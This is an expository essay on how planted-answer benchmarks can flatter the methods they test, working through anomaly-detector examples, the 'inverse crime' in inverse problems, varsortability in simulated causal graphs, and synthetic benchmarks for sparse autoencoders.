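# How planted-structure benchmarks can flatter the methods they are meant to test

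## What a planted-structure benchmark is and how it can mislead

A planted-structure benchmark tests an analysis method on data or models in which the designers have planted a known answer. Researchers use such benchmarks in causal discovery, anomaly detection, the study of neural networks' internals, and other fields where nobody can look up the true answer. For example, a designer can write equations in which some variables cause others, generate a table of numbers from them, and check whether a causal discovery method recovers the causes from the table alone. This makes the method's output easy to score, but the designer also chose how to plant the answer. If that choice fits the method's assumptions, the method can score very well and still be of little use on real data.

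### Why researchers plant answers

Anomaly detection is the simplest case. Fraud and machine faults are rare and often go unnoticed, so a dataset of real transactions or sensor readings seldom comes with a complete list of its anomalies. A researcher who inserts fake anomalies knows where they are.

Interpretability research, which studies how neural networks compute their outputs, has a harder version of the problem. When a language model processes a word, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers often suppose that these numbers are a mixture of features, which are properties of the input that the network represents internally, such as the text being in French. They often model each feature as a direction in the space of possible activations. A method can propose a list of features for a real network, but researchers have no list of the true features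 to compare it with. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, therefore generate artificial activations from 16,384 directions they chose. They use this data to test sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses the same data to check whether the usual scores for sparse autoencoders track their true quality, a check that requires knowing the true features.

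In reward learning, the missing truth is what people want. Chatbot developers often train a reward model, a network that scores how much people would like a piece of text, and then train the chatbot to produce text that scores highly. Human judgements are expensive to collect, and people disagree. Some experiments therefore replace the people with a formula or a second reward model, which the experimenters can consult as often as they like and treat as correct.

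The generator is the procedure that produces the data or models, including the planted answer. A generator is matched to a method if it satisfies the method's assumptions, and misspecified for that method if it breaks at least one of them. The same generator can therefore be matched to one method and misspecified for another.

### Two detectors and two ways of planting

A small example shows how much can depend on that pairing. Suppose two sensors on a machine measure nearly the same thing. After rescaling, a normal reading is a pair of standard normal values (mean 0, standard deviation 1) with a correlation of 0.95. Detector E looks for extreme values and flags a reading if either value is above 3 or below −3. Detector D looks for disagreement between the sensors and flags a reading if the two values differ by more than 0.95. That threshold is three standard deviations of the difference,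 which has a variance of 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.95 = 0.1 and so a standard deviation of about 0.32. E raises false alarms on about 0.4% of normal readings and D on about 0.3%.

Now suppose the designer plants anomalies by adding 6 to both values, as a power surge might. The first value alone will exceed 3 unless it started below −3, which happens about once in 740 readings, so E catches over 99.8% of the anomalies. Adding the same amount to both values leaves their difference unchanged, so D flags the planted anomalies exactly as often as it flags normal readings.

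If the designer instead plants anomalies by reversing the correlation, one sensor tends to go up when the other goes down. Each value alone still follows the standard normal distribution, so E catches only about 0.4% of the anomalies, the same as its false-alarm rate. The difference between the two values now has a variance of 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.95 = 3.9 and a standard deviation of about 1.97, so it exceeds 0.95 in absolute value about 63% of the time.

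| Detector | False alarms on normal readings | Caught when 6 is added to both values | Caught when the correlation is reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| E (extreme values) | about 0.4% | over 99.8% | about 0.4% |
| D (difference) | about 0.3% | about 0.3% | about 63% |

The detectors were the same in both tests, so the choice of plant alone decides which one wins. A paper that reported only the first plant would present E as nearly perfect and D as worthless, even though every number in it would be correct. This can happen without the designer intending it, because someone who thinks of anomalies as extreme values will tend to build a detector like E and test it by planting extreme values. Mixing the two plants in one benchmark only partly solves the problem, because the designer still has to pick the proportions. E has the higher overall catch rate when more than about 39% of the planted anomalies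 are of the added-6 kind, and D has it below that. A crossed design reports every method on every generator separately, as the table does.

Two kinds of reference score help interpret such results. A trivial baseline is a very simple or partly random method that should score badly if the benchmark measures what it claims to. Here it could be a detector that flags 0.3% of all readings at random, and D does no better than that on the first plant. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) froze parts of sparse autoencoders at random values before training them on activations from real language models. On a standard measure of how interpretable the learned features are, these partly random versions scored 0.87 and the fully trained ones 0.90. A high score on that measure is therefore weak evidence that training found the network's real features.

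An oracle baseline is a method that receives the true labels or structure, and it shows how much of the answer is recoverable. No detector could catch 100% of the anomalies in the second plant without also flagging normal readings, because the two kinds of reading overlap around zero, so 100% is the wrong standard for D's 63%. If misses and false alarms count equally, the best rule for a detector that knows both distributions is to flag a reading whenever its two values have opposite signs. That rule catches about 90% of the anomalies and wrongly flags about 10% of normal readings. On the artificial activations of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, classifiers trained on the true labels reached an average F1 score (a combined measure of misses and false alarms, with 1 as perfect) of 0.974. The best sparse autoencoder reached about 0.88, a shortfall due to the autoencoders rather than to missing information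 in the data.

### The inverse crime

Applied mathematicians call the most direct version of this problem an "inverse crime". An inverse problem is the task of working back from measurements to whatever produced them, such as finding an object's shape from the way it scatters sound. Solving one requires a forward model, which computes the measurements that a given object would produce. To test a solver, a researcher can invent an object, compute its measurements and see whether the solver recovers the object. The inverse crime is using the same model both to generate these synthetic data and to invert them. David Colton and Rainer Kress coined the term in a textbook on scattering first published in 1992. They warned that the inversion could become trivial and asked for "a forward solver which has no connection to the inverse solver" (quoted in Wirgin, 2004, *The inverse crime*).

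A textbook chapter, *Naïve Reconstructions and Inverse Crimes*, demonstrates the effect on the problem of sharpening a blurred signal. The chapter represents the signal by its values at 64 points and the blur by a matrix. Multiplying the signal by the matrix and then by the matrix's inverse gives what looks like a perfect reconstruction. The chapter then produces the blurred data differently, by widening the blur by 2.5%, computing the result at 1,000 points, and interpolating back to the original 64. The same inversion now fails badly, even without added noise, because sharpening greatly amplifies small errors in the data, and the data in the first test had no errors.

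The course notes *Noise, Model Mismatch, and the Inverse Crime* express this in one line of algebra. Let K be the model inside the solver and x the object as the solver represents it, and let K′ and x′ be the richer model and finer object that produced the data. With noise e, the measurements are

y = Kx + (K′x′ − Kx) + e.

The term in brackets is the model discrepancy, which is everything about the measurements that the solver's model does not capture. Real measurements always have some discrepancy, but the term is zero by construction if the researcher generates the data with K and x.

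Wirgin asked what "no connection" could mean, since any two useful models of the same physical system must have something in common. He studied the simplest case, with one unknown number p and one measurement d, and wrote the two models as series that could keep different numbers of terms. To put numbers into his formulas, suppose that the data come from d = p − p² and that p is 0.4, so d is 0.24. Inverting with the same formula gives two solutions, 0.4 and 0.6. This matched inversion is not trivial, because it gives a wrong answer along with the right one, and the researcher can see from this that one measurement is not enough to determine p. Inverting with the shorter formula d = p gives only 0.24, which is 40% too low. Wirgin concluded that anyone who wants to recover the unknown very accurately should not follow Colton and Kress's advice.

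The argument shows that a matched test can be useful, especially for revealing that several answers fit the same data. It is weaker as an objection to the warning. With real measurements nobody has the exact formula, as Wirgin pointed out, and a user of the shorter one would face an error like the 40%. Someone deciding whether to trust the shorter formula needs to know about that error, and a test that used the shorter formula on both sides would have shown no error.

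Researchers have mostly settled for less than "no connection", usually by simulating the data on a finer grid than the one used for reconstruction. In *EIT Reconstruction Algorithms*, a 2003 review of methods for imaging the body with weak electric currents, Lionheart recommended an independent forward model and treated the finer grid as the minimum. He added that the fine grid should not merely subdivide the cells of the coarse one, because the simulated object should not sit on a grid that the reconstruction program already has. Researchers still run such checks. *AdjointFlow* (2026) trains a model to reconstruct objects from scattered waves and seismic recordings, and tests it on data from numerical solvers with a different order of accuracy from the one that produced the training data. For the seismic recordings, the change made a negligible difference.

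A result like that is reassuring about numerical error but little else, since the solvers all approximate the same equations. If the equations leave out something that matters in the field, the training and test data both leave it out. *Asteroid models from generalised projections* (2020) makes the same point for astronomers who infer the shapes of asteroids from observations. In addition to changing the grid, they should include non-Gaussian elements in the simulated noise and make the simulated surface scatter light by a different rule from the solver's, with some randomness from place to place.

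### Matches that nobody planned

The inverse crime is easy to spot when the same code generates the test data and analyzes it. Other matches between the data and the method are harder to see. In causal discovery, for example, the variance of simulated variables often increased from cause to effect. This pattern, called varsortability, let methods infer the causal order from the variances.

Shimron, Tamir and colleagues (2022), in *Implicit data crimes*, found a hidden match in data from real patients. They studied software that reconstructs magnetic resonance images from incomplete scans. A scanner records the spatial frequencies of an image, and many commercial scanners then pad the outer frequencies with zeros to produce a larger picture. Public databases mostly store the finished pictures. Researchers often convert these back into what looks like raw scanner data, discard most of it, and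 test whether their software can fill the gap. Common sampling schemes keep more of the centre, where all the genuine measurements lie after padding. With the default padding, a test that nominally kept 17% of the data kept up to 38% of the genuine measurements. As a result, the measured error of three well-known algorithms fell by 26% to 42%, and none of that improvement would carry over to a real scan.

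Incentives also favor benchmarks that flatter new methods. Bartoš, Pawel and Siepe (2025), in *Living Synthetic Benchmarks*, observe that statisticians often introduce a new method along with the simulation that tests it, under pressure to show that the method beats existing ones. Pawel, Kook and Reeve (2022), in *Pitfalls and Potentials in Simulation Studies*, invented a prediction method with no expected advantage and made it appear superior to established competitors through questionable choices in a simulation study. Real data often do little to constrain such choices. *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods* (2017) reviewed 100 articles with simulations from a single journal volume. Of the 97 that generated data from a parametric model, 69 based none of the model's parameter values on data.

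### What a matched test is good for

Matched tests still have value. Lionheart describes the fully matched, noise-free test as a natural first step, because a program that fails it probably contains a mistake. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso defend their benchmark similarly. They built it so that features are directions, as sparse autoencoders assume, and they call it a "lower-bound test" because an autoencoder that fails under these conditions is unlikely to work on a real language model. The reasoning is sound, but it makes only failure informative. Passing would show that an autoencoder works if features are directions, and researchers still want to find out whether they are.

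A more ambitious defence is that matched tests can at least rank methods. *Loss Functions for Neural Networks for Image Processing* (2015) compares several training objectives for image restoration, using one process to generate both the training and the test data. It acknowledges that this is arguably an inverse crime, but argues that a forward model should resemble the physical system as closely as possible, a point it also takes from Colton and Kress. It adds that a different forward model might lower all the scores but should not change the relationship between the objectives. That relationship held when the researchers varied the width of the blur in the test data.

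It does not always hold. In *InverseNet*, Yang and Yuan (2026) tested software that recovers video frames after a camera has compressed several of them into one exposure through a patterned mask. They scored the results in decibels, where a gain of 10 means one-tenth the squared error. When the software had an exact description of the camera, a deep network called EfficientSCI scored 35.39 and a classical algorithm, GAP-TV, scored 26.75. They then simulated small faults in the camera, including a mask half a pixel out of place, without correcting the description given to the software. EfficientSCI fell to 14.81 and GAP-TV to 15.81, which reversed their order. With the true description of the faulty camera (an oracle baseline), they recovered to 27.38 and 26.01. In a second type of camera, which records many wavelengths at once, the deep networks lost nearly all their lead in decibels but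 kept a clear one on a measure of structural similarity.

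## Simulated causal graphs that gave away the answer in their variances

Causal discovery means working out from data which variables cause which. A biologist might have measurements of eleven proteins in hundreds of cells and want to know which proteins affect which others. Experiments could show this, but they can be expensive, unethical or impossible, so researchers have developed algorithms that look for causes in observations alone. The output is a directed acyclic graph (DAG), which has an arrow from each cause to each of its direct effects and contains no loops.

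Few real datasets come with a causal graph that experts trust, so most evaluations use simulated data. The usual program draws a random graph, gives each arrow a random strength, and computes each variable as a weighted sum of its direct causes plus random noise. A family of methods that began with NOTEARS in 2018 did very well on such tests. Older algorithms typically search through graphs one change at a time. NOTEARS treats the strengths of all possible arrows as continuous numbers and adjusts them together to reduce prediction error, while ruling out loops. In *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021) argued that much of this success came from a clue in the simulated data.

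### The clue

Suppose X causes Y and Y causes Z. X has variance 1, Y is 1.5X plus noise, and Z is 1.5Y plus noise, where each noise term has variance 1. The variance of Y is then 1.5² × 1 + 1 = 3.25, and that of Z is 1.5² × 3.25 + 1, or about 8.3. Variance grows along the chain because each step amplifies the cause's variance and adds noise. Sorting the three variables by variance therefore recovers the causal order without examining how they relate to each other. Standardising the data, which means dividing each variable by its standard deviation, makes all three variances 1 and removes this clue.

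The variances are a valuable clue because the relationships between variables often don't determine which way the arrows point. In both the chain X → Y → Z and its reverse, X and Z are related but become independent once Y is known. If the noise is Gaussian and of unknown size, no algorithm can tell the two chains apart without a further assumption. Graphs that imply the same independences form an equivalence class, and many algorithms aim to recover only that class.

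Reisach and colleagues introduced varsortability to measure how well variance indicates causal order. It is the fraction of directed paths in the true graph that end in a variable with a higher variance than the starting variable. Ties count as half, and several paths of the same length between the same two variables count once. In the chain above, variance rises along all three paths (X to Y, Y to Z, and X to Z through Y), so varsortability is 1. A value of 0 means that variance always falls from cause to effect, and standardised data always score 0.5.

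Common simulation settings make high varsortability almost inevitable. Programs often draw each arrow's strength uniformly between 0.5 and 2 and give it a random sign, so about two-thirds of the strengths are larger than 1 in magnitude. If an arrow is that strong and the two variables have no other connection, the effect must have a higher variance than its cause. Varsortability averaged above 0.94 in Reisach and colleagues' linear simulations and above 0.71 in common nonlinear ones.

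### A baseline that sorts by variance

To find out how far the clue alone could go, they wrote a trivial baseline called sortnregress:

1. Sort the variables from lowest to highest variance.
2. Predict each variable from all the variables before it, using a form of regression (the lasso) that sets weak coefficients to exactly zero.
3. Draw an arrow for every coefficient that is not zero.

On standardised data the order in step 1 is arbitrary, so the same program serves as a random baseline.

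The tests compared sortnregress with other algorithms on graphs of 10, 30 and 50 variables, with 1,000 observations each. Every algorithm ran on both raw and standardised data. One score counted the arrows that had to be added, deleted or reversed to correct the graph. Another counted the pairs of variables for which the graph would lead to a wrong prediction about an intervention. On raw data, sortnregress matched NOTEARS and its relative GOLEM. On standardised data, NOTEARS and the version of GOLEM that assumes equal noise did far worse, and they failed to recover even the equivalence class. A conventional step-by-step search that used the same error measure as NOTEARS also did far worse on standardised data, which suggests that the error measure mattered more than the continuous optimisation.

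Sorting by variance also worked when the effects were nonlinear. In that test, Reisach and colleagues drew an arrow from every variable to every other variable with a higher variance. On sparse random graphs, this gave an average of 7.7 wrong intervention predictions, compared with 27.9 for a random order. On denser graphs with a few highly connected variables, the averages were 7.6 and 59.5.

The error measure in NOTEARS depends on the variables' variances, even though the method never sorts variables explicitly. The measure adds up the squared error that remains after predicting each variable from its direct causes, and a variable without causes contributes its whole variance. For X and Y above, an arrow from X to Y leaves an error of 1 + 1 = 2, and an arrow from Y to X leaves 3.25 + 0.31 = 3.56, so the true direction has the lower error. After standardising, both directions leave 1.31.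 Changing the units of X from centimetres to millimetres, for example, would raise its variance to 100 and the errors to 101 and about 34, so the wrong direction would have the lower error.

### A dispute about the explanation

Ng, Huang and Zhang (2023) disputed this account in *Structure Learning with Continuous Optimization*. Ng and Zhang had helped develop GOLEM. The paper's example has three variables and a varsortability of 1. In 100 simulations of a million observations each, NOTEARS and GOLEM returned the wrong graph every time, so high varsortability does not guarantee that these methods succeed.

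They also offered another explanation for the drop after standardising. The error measure in NOTEARS is guaranteed to favor the true graph only if the noise terms have roughly equal variances. Standardising rescales the noise too, so on this account there was no reason to expect NOTEARS to work on standardised data. In the chain above, standardising changes the three noise variances from 1 each to 1, 0.31 and 0.12. In simulated graphs of 50 variables, at one of the densities that Reisach and colleagues used, the largest noise variance after standardising was on average about 2,079 times the smallest.

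This is a good objection to treating standardised data as a neutral test, but it does little to defend the original scores. Whether noise variances are equal depends on the units of measurement, and real datasets often mix units with no natural common scale. Simulations with equal or similar noise variances are matched to NOTEARS, much as in an inverse crime, and the high scores show how it performs when that match holds.

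The match does not help every method. Ng and colleagues tested a version of GOLEM that allows unequal noise on data with a varsortability of 0.97. Starting from an empty graph, it made about 120 errors, whereas leaving the graph empty would have made 50. PC and FGES, two older algorithms that do not depend on scale, made fewer than two errors on average.

### Clues that survive standardising

If the only problem were the variances, researchers could standardise every benchmark and move on. Even in 2021, though, Reisach and colleagues showed that this was not enough. In the chain above, the correlation between X and Y is 0.83 and the correlation between Y and Z is 0.94. Correlations tend to strengthen along the causal order because noise makes up a shrinking share of each variable, and standardising does not change correlations. They simulated chains with strengths between 0.5 and 2 in magnitude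 and tried to guess which end came first:

| Variables in the chain | Correct by variance, raw data | Correct by variance, standardised data | Correct by rising correlations, standardised data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 98% | 50% | 73% |
| 5 | 99% | 50% | 87% |
| 10 | 99% | 50% | 97% |

*A Scale-Invariant Sorting Criterion to Find a Causal Order* (Reisach, Tami and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea from chains to graphs in general, using R², the share of a variable's variance that a regression on all the other variables can explain. R²-sortability is defined like varsortability, with R² in place of variance. R² is an imperfect clue to the causal order. In the three-variable chain, it is 0.69 for X, 0.91 for Y and 0.88 for Z, because Y has a neighbour on each side to help predict it. Sorting by R² therefore puts X first but swaps Y and Z, so R²-sortability is two-thirds.

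In larger simulations the clue is often strong. The researchers proved that R² approaches 1 along a lengthening chain if the logarithm of the strengths' magnitude is positive on average, as it is for strengths drawn uniformly from between 0.5 and 2. They then replaced variance with R² in their baseline and tested it on 1,000 standardised datasets of 20 variables. They helped PC and FGES by pointing those methods' undirected arrows the right way wherever they could. On graphs with a few highly connected variables, the baseline still beat both methods at all but the lowest levels of R²-sortability. On ordinary random graphs, it needed R²-sortability close to 1 to beat PC and to match or exceed FGES.

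Other researchers responded with new generators that control these patterns. Reisach, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *A Topological Sorting Criterion for Random Causal Directed Acyclic Graphs*, then found a third clue in the shape of the graph. They call two variables relatives if one causes the other, directly or indirectly, or if they share a cause. For example, if A and B both cause C, then C has two relatives and A and B have one each. The number of relatives never falls from cause to effect, and in random graphs of common densities it usually rises. An algorithm can estimate how many relatives a variable has by counting the other variables correlated with it.

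This pattern is a property of the graph itself, so changing the strengths or the noise cannot remove it. On moderately sparse graphs from three generators designed to counteract the earlier clues, sorting by relatives did at least as well as sorting by R². In the same experiments, DAGMA, a 2022 method related to NOTEARS, was competitive only on data that had not been standardised in any way.

Fixing leaks one at a time addresses only the patterns that someone has already found, and a repair can introduce a new bias. Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald (2026), in *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards*, examined a generator that standardises each variable during the simulation. This reduces varsortability, but it also confines the strengths of causal links to a narrower range, where real links are more likely to leave only faint correlations. That makes the test harder for algorithms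 that rely on detecting those correlations, for a reason unrelated to variance.

### Real data can be sortable too

All of this assumes that sortability is an artefact of simulation. Lohse and Wahl (2024), in *Sortability of Time Series Data*, checked this assumption on two real systems with known causal structure: river flow, where water upstream affects water downstream, and the Causal Chamber, a set of laboratory devices built for testing causal discovery algorithms.

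The river and Causal Chamber data were both sortable, but in opposite directions. Varsortability was 0.07 for the Danube and between 0.29 and 0.43 for three parts of the Colorado. In 16 of the 17 Chamber datasets it was 0.9 or higher. R²-sortability showed the reverse pattern, at 0.61 to 0.95 for the rivers and below 0.5 for every Chamber dataset. Lohse and Wahl hypothesize physical reasons for this. A river widens towards its mouth, which dampens the effect of extreme flows, whereas in the Chamber noise may build up with distance from the settings the experimenter controls.

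They conclude that it may be premature to discard the scale of the data as arbitrary. Wahl also co-wrote *Unitless Unrestricted Markov-Consistent SCM Generation* (2025), which presents one of the new generators and argues from the same figures that if real systems can lie at either extreme, simulations that nearly always lean toward one of them are unrealistic. The two conclusions are compatible, since variance can carry causal information in a particular system without pointing the same way in every system.

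A strong pattern also doesn't guarantee a good result. On the Danube data, sorting by falling variance scored 0.20 on the F1 measure, better than a random order at 0.11 but far below the 0.56 of PCMCI+, an algorithm based on independence tests. On one Chamber dataset, sorting by rising variance scored 0.37 and PCMCI+ only 0.08. A well-known set of protein measurements, with 11 proteins and 17 accepted arrows, has an R²-sortability of 0.82, but Reisach and colleagues found that sorting by R² gave about 48 wrong intervention predictions on average. PC gave about 44, so neither method did much better than a graph with no arrows, which gives 53.

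Kugler and colleagues go further than Lohse and Wahl and ask why researchers reject sortability as an assumption. Weichwald, one of Kugler's co-authors, also co-wrote the papers that identified the three clues. All causal discovery from observations needs assumptions that are hard or impossible to test. A common one is faithfulness, the assumption that no independence in the data is a coincidence, such as one produced by two causal effects cancelling exactly. Researchers also accept the assumption of equal noise variances, although it depends on units, as varsortability does. If varsortability is exactly 1, sorting and regression recover the graph given enough data, and Kugler and colleagues see no stated principle that makes this assumption less legitimate than the others.

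They are right that the field has been inconsistent, and calling varsortability a mere artefact now looks too strong. But the criticism of the benchmarks still holds, because the papers that reported high scores did not present variance rising from cause to effect as a condition for success. Readers could not have known that the results might depend on this condition, or that the Danube would violate it almost completely. Anyone relying on it needs a reason to expect this pattern in the system they are studying. As Lohse and Wahl acknowledge, a person who knows that much about the physics may not need causal discovery.

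## Sparse autoencoders tested on synthetic features

Researchers who test sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on synthetic activations usually generate the activations with the same equation that an SAE uses to reconstruct them. This match is deliberate, unlike the one between the variances and the methods in the causal simulations. SAEs often fail these synthetic tests anyway, and two benchmarks from 2026 give very different impressions of how badly.

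### The equation they share

An SAE turns an activation a into a longer list of numbers f, whose entries are mostly zero and normally never negative. Each entry is the strength of one latent, which is the SAE's candidate for a feature. The SAE then tries to rebuild a from f:

f = σ(W_enc(a − b_dec) + b_enc)

â = W_dec f + b_dec

The first line is the encoder. It takes the dot product of the activation with each of a set of learned directions, adds a constant to each result, and applies a function σ that sets low values to zero. The second line is the decoder. It multiplies each latent's strength by that latent's learned direction (a column of W_dec), sums the results, and adds a constant vector b_dec. Training makes the reconstruction â as close as possible to a while keeping the number of active latents small. L0 is the average number of active latents per input.

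The main types of SAE differ in how they keep L0 small. The original type, ReLU, sets negative values to zero and is trained with a penalty on the total strength of its latents. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent. TopK keeps only the k strongest latents for each input, while BatchTopK keeps the strongest across a batch of inputs, so the number per input can vary. Matryoshka SAEs also train the first few latents to reconstruct the activation as well as they can on their own, then a larger group to do the same, and so on. This encourages the first latents to represent general concepts.

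The standard generator of synthetic activations is

a = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + c_N d_N + b,

where the d's are fixed directions, one for each planted feature, and the c's say how strongly each feature is present. Writing the decoder out in the same way gives â = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_L w_L + b_dec. The two agree term by term:

| Generator | SAE decoder |
|---|---|
| N fixed directions | L learned directions |
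| strengths that are never negative and mostly zero | strengths that are never negative and mostly zero |
| contributions simply add up | contributions simply add up |
| one constant vector b | one constant vector b_dec |

If the SAE has at least as many latents as planted features, it could reproduce every activation perfectly by copying the features' directions and strengths. The decoder can therefore express the true answer, which nobody can guarantee for a real language model.

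The encoder is not matched to the synthetic data in this way. When there are more features than dimensions, the directions have to overlap, so a dot product with one direction also picks up a little of the other active features. For example, if two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.15 and one feature is active at strength 5, the dot product with the other direction is 0.75 even when its feature is absent. An encoder that thresholds a single set of dot products can't always distinguish this overlap from a weak feature. An SAE could therefore have all the right directions and still make mistakes about which features are present, so these tests are not a complete inverse crime.

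Benchmarks also differ in how much information about the planted features they use to set up the SAE. Korznikov and colleagues planted 3,200 features with an average of 20 active at a time, then gave each SAE 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso planted 16,384 features with an average of 34 active, but gave their SAEs 4,096 latents and tried L0 values from 15 to 45. This is closer to working with a real model, where both the number of features and the average number active are unknown. But their best score comes from the best L0 in that range, which can't be identified without knowing the planted features.

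### A large benchmark with correlated features

SynthSAEBench, the benchmark that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built, adds some of the complications that researchers expect in language models. It produces each activation in four steps:

1. Decide which of the 16,384 features fire. The most common has a 40% chance and the rarest 0.05%, and some features tend to fire together.
2. Give each firing feature a strength, usually around 4 to 5.
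3. Apply a hierarchy to 10,880 of the features. A specific feature (such as "dog") can fire only if its parent ("animal") does, and features with the same parent exclude each other.
4. Multiply each direction by its strength and add everything up in a space of 768 dimensions.

The F1 score treats each latent as a yes-or-no detector for the planted feature whose direction it most resembles. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs latents with features one to one and averages the cosine similarity of each pair. The best F1, 0.88, came from a Matryoshka SAE that was poor at reconstruction. Classifiers trained on the true labels scored 0.974, but the two results are not exactly comparable because the classifiers covered the 4,096 most common features, whereas the SAE's score covers whichever features its latents happened to resemble.

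Matching Pursuit SAEs showed the opposite pattern, with the best reconstruction of the five types tested but poor F1 and MCC scores. They replace the ordinary encoder with a step-by-step search. The search picks the latent whose direction has the largest dot product with the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats on the remainder until it has made k picks.

To find out why, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso lowered the number of dimensions from 1,536 to 256, which made the features overlap more. As overlap increased, the other SAEs explained less of the variance in the activations, but Matching Pursuit SAEs explained more, even as their F1 and MCC fell. This is probably because each latent the search picks can reduce the error by exploiting a chance overlap, whether or not it corresponds to a feature. A researcher comparing these SAEs on a real model by reconstruction alone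 would have chosen the one that had learned the features badly.

The general pattern held when the researchers changed the correlations, the firing rates and the depth of the hierarchy. But when they made the strength of each feature vary much more from one input to the next, the ReLU SAE, which was otherwise weak, had the highest MCC of any type. The choice of generator can therefore affect the ranking even when every generator satisfies the decoder's equation.

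### A simpler plant with worse results

Korznikov and colleagues left out correlations and hierarchy and placed 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions. In one version, every feature had the same 0.625% chance of firing. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 planted directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any latent. TopK recovered 99.9% of the planted directions.

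The researchers suggest that TopK did better than BatchTopK because its strict limit on active latents makes training less likely to settle on a wrong solution. A closer fit to the generator can't explain the result. Each feature fires independently, so the number of active features varies around 20 with a standard deviation of about 4.5, and BatchTopK allows for that variation while TopK does not. Even in a matched test, where a correct solution is guaranteed to exist, training may fail to find it.

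In the other version, each feature's chance of firing ranged from about 3 in a million to about 6 in 100, because features in real models seem to fire at very unequal rates. All four types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three types recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them common ones. The training objective helps explain this, since ignoring a feature that rarely fires adds very little to the average reconstruction error.

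### Why the two benchmarks look so different

A best F1 of 0.88 sounds much better than a recovery rate of 7% to 9%, although both results come from synthetic data built on the same equation. One possible reason is how crowded the features are. Compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, offers a rule of thumb for this. Finding the k nonzero entries in a list of m numbers takes roughly 2k ln(m/k) random measurements if the method is a standard efficient one. The dimensions of an activation play the role of measurements here:

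| | Korznikov and colleagues | Chanin and Garriga-Alonso |
|---|---|---|
| Planted features (m) | 3,200 | 16,384 |
| Average number active (k) | 20 | 34 |
| Dimensions suggested by the rule | about 200 | about 420 |
| Dimensions available | 100 | 768 |

Neither paper makes this comparison, but it suggests that the simpler benchmark is much harder in one respect, because it has half the dimensions the rule requires, while SynthSAEBench has nearly twice as many as required. A rough calculation of the interference in the encoder's dot products supports this. In the simpler benchmark, an absent feature typically gets a reading about half as large as a present feature's strength, compared with about a fifth in SynthSAEBench.

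The rule covers only the case where the directions are already known and the strengths must be worked out from one activation. An SAE has to learn the directions, but it can use millions of activations to do so. TopK scored 99.9%, which shows that the directions were learnable even in 100 dimensions. Crowding may therefore explain why the task was hard, but it does not by itself explain why the other three types did worse.

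Korznikov and colleagues also test rarer features. In their version with unequal frequencies, about half of the 3,200 features fire less often than the rarest feature in SynthSAEBench. Their recovery rate covers every planted feature, including those that no latent resembles, whereas the F1 score in SynthSAEBench covers only the features that latents do resemble. An SAE with 4,096 latents could therefore score 1.0 on F1 while recovering only a quarter of SynthSAEBench's 16,384 features.

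Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four types of SAE on SynthSAEBench. They measured the cosine similarity between each planted feature and the latent closest to it, and averaged the results. With k set to 20, TopK scored 0.64, JumpReLU 0.44, BatchTopK 0.32 and Matryoshka 0.31. Matryoshka came last on the data where Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had ranked it first, though TopK was not among the five types those two had tested. The two teams used different scores and different training settings, so both rankings can be correct, but a researcher choosing an SAE could reach opposite conclusions from the same synthetic data.

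### Is failure on a matched test damning?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's "lower-bound" argument is that failure on matched data bodes badly for real models. It works well against the common excuse that SAEs disappoint on real models because the models' features may not be simple directions. SynthSAEBench shows that SAEs also make mistakes when the features are directions, so that excuse cannot be the whole explanation.

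Concluding that an SAE will fail on a real model because it fails on synthetic data generally requires the synthetic data to be at least as easy as real activations in every way that matters, and nobody can check this. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that their features overlap about as much as a billion features would in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model from Google. They acknowledge that they don't know how many features real models have or how strongly those features correlate. If real features overlap less, an SAE could fail the benchmark and still work on the model. Korznikov and colleagues similarly assume that a more realistic setting would only be harder. Adding correlations probably makes the task harder, but adding dimensions makes it easier, and real models have thousands of dimensions.

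The SAEs tested in SynthSAEBench have fewer latents than the data has features. An SAE this small can reduce its error by blending several features into one latent, so some of its mistakes may come from its size and not its design. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reply that SAEs for real models are also too small, and that researchers should look for designs that learn clean features anyway. That is a reasonable goal, but a test with too few latents is not the best case for an SAE.

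Success on the benchmark is weaker evidence. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that SynthSAEBench reproduces several patterns already known from language models, such as Matryoshka SAEs doing well on other measures despite poor reconstruction, and BatchTopK and JumpReLU performing about equally. This gives some reason to think that improvements on the benchmark will carry over to language models. The evidence would be stronger if a pattern had appeared on the benchmark before researchers found it in a real model.

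Korznikov and colleagues found that TopK's advantage did not carry over to real activations, where partly random versions of TopK scored nearly as well as the trained one. They call the advantage an artefact of the simplified setup. They may be right, but their evidence for this is weak. They also argue that the scores available for real models cannot be used to determine whether an SAE has learned the true features. If so, those scores can't show that TopK failed to learn them.

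Synthetic data can also leave out a property of real activations that ruins SAEs. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) trained SAEs with the same settings on many networks and counted dead latents, which never fire. Almost no latents were dead on the language model GPT-2, but 72% were dead on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. The cause was a large offset in the activations, where some coordinates had a high and nearly constant value for every input.

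To see why this matters, let μ be the average activation and w a latent's encoder direction. Before the threshold, the latent's reading is

w·a = w·μ + w·(a − μ).

Only the second term depends on the input. If μ is large and w points away from it, the first term is so negative that no input can make the latent fire. The researchers measured the offset by γ, the length of μ divided by the overall spread of the activations. They derived that the share of latents that get no positive reading from any of 100,000 inputs at the start of training is about Φ(−4.26/γ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This share is close to zero when γ is 1, about 20% when γ is 5, and about 39% when γ is 15, which is roughly AlphaFold3's γ. TopK SAEs lose many more latents because those with small positive readings are never among the top k.

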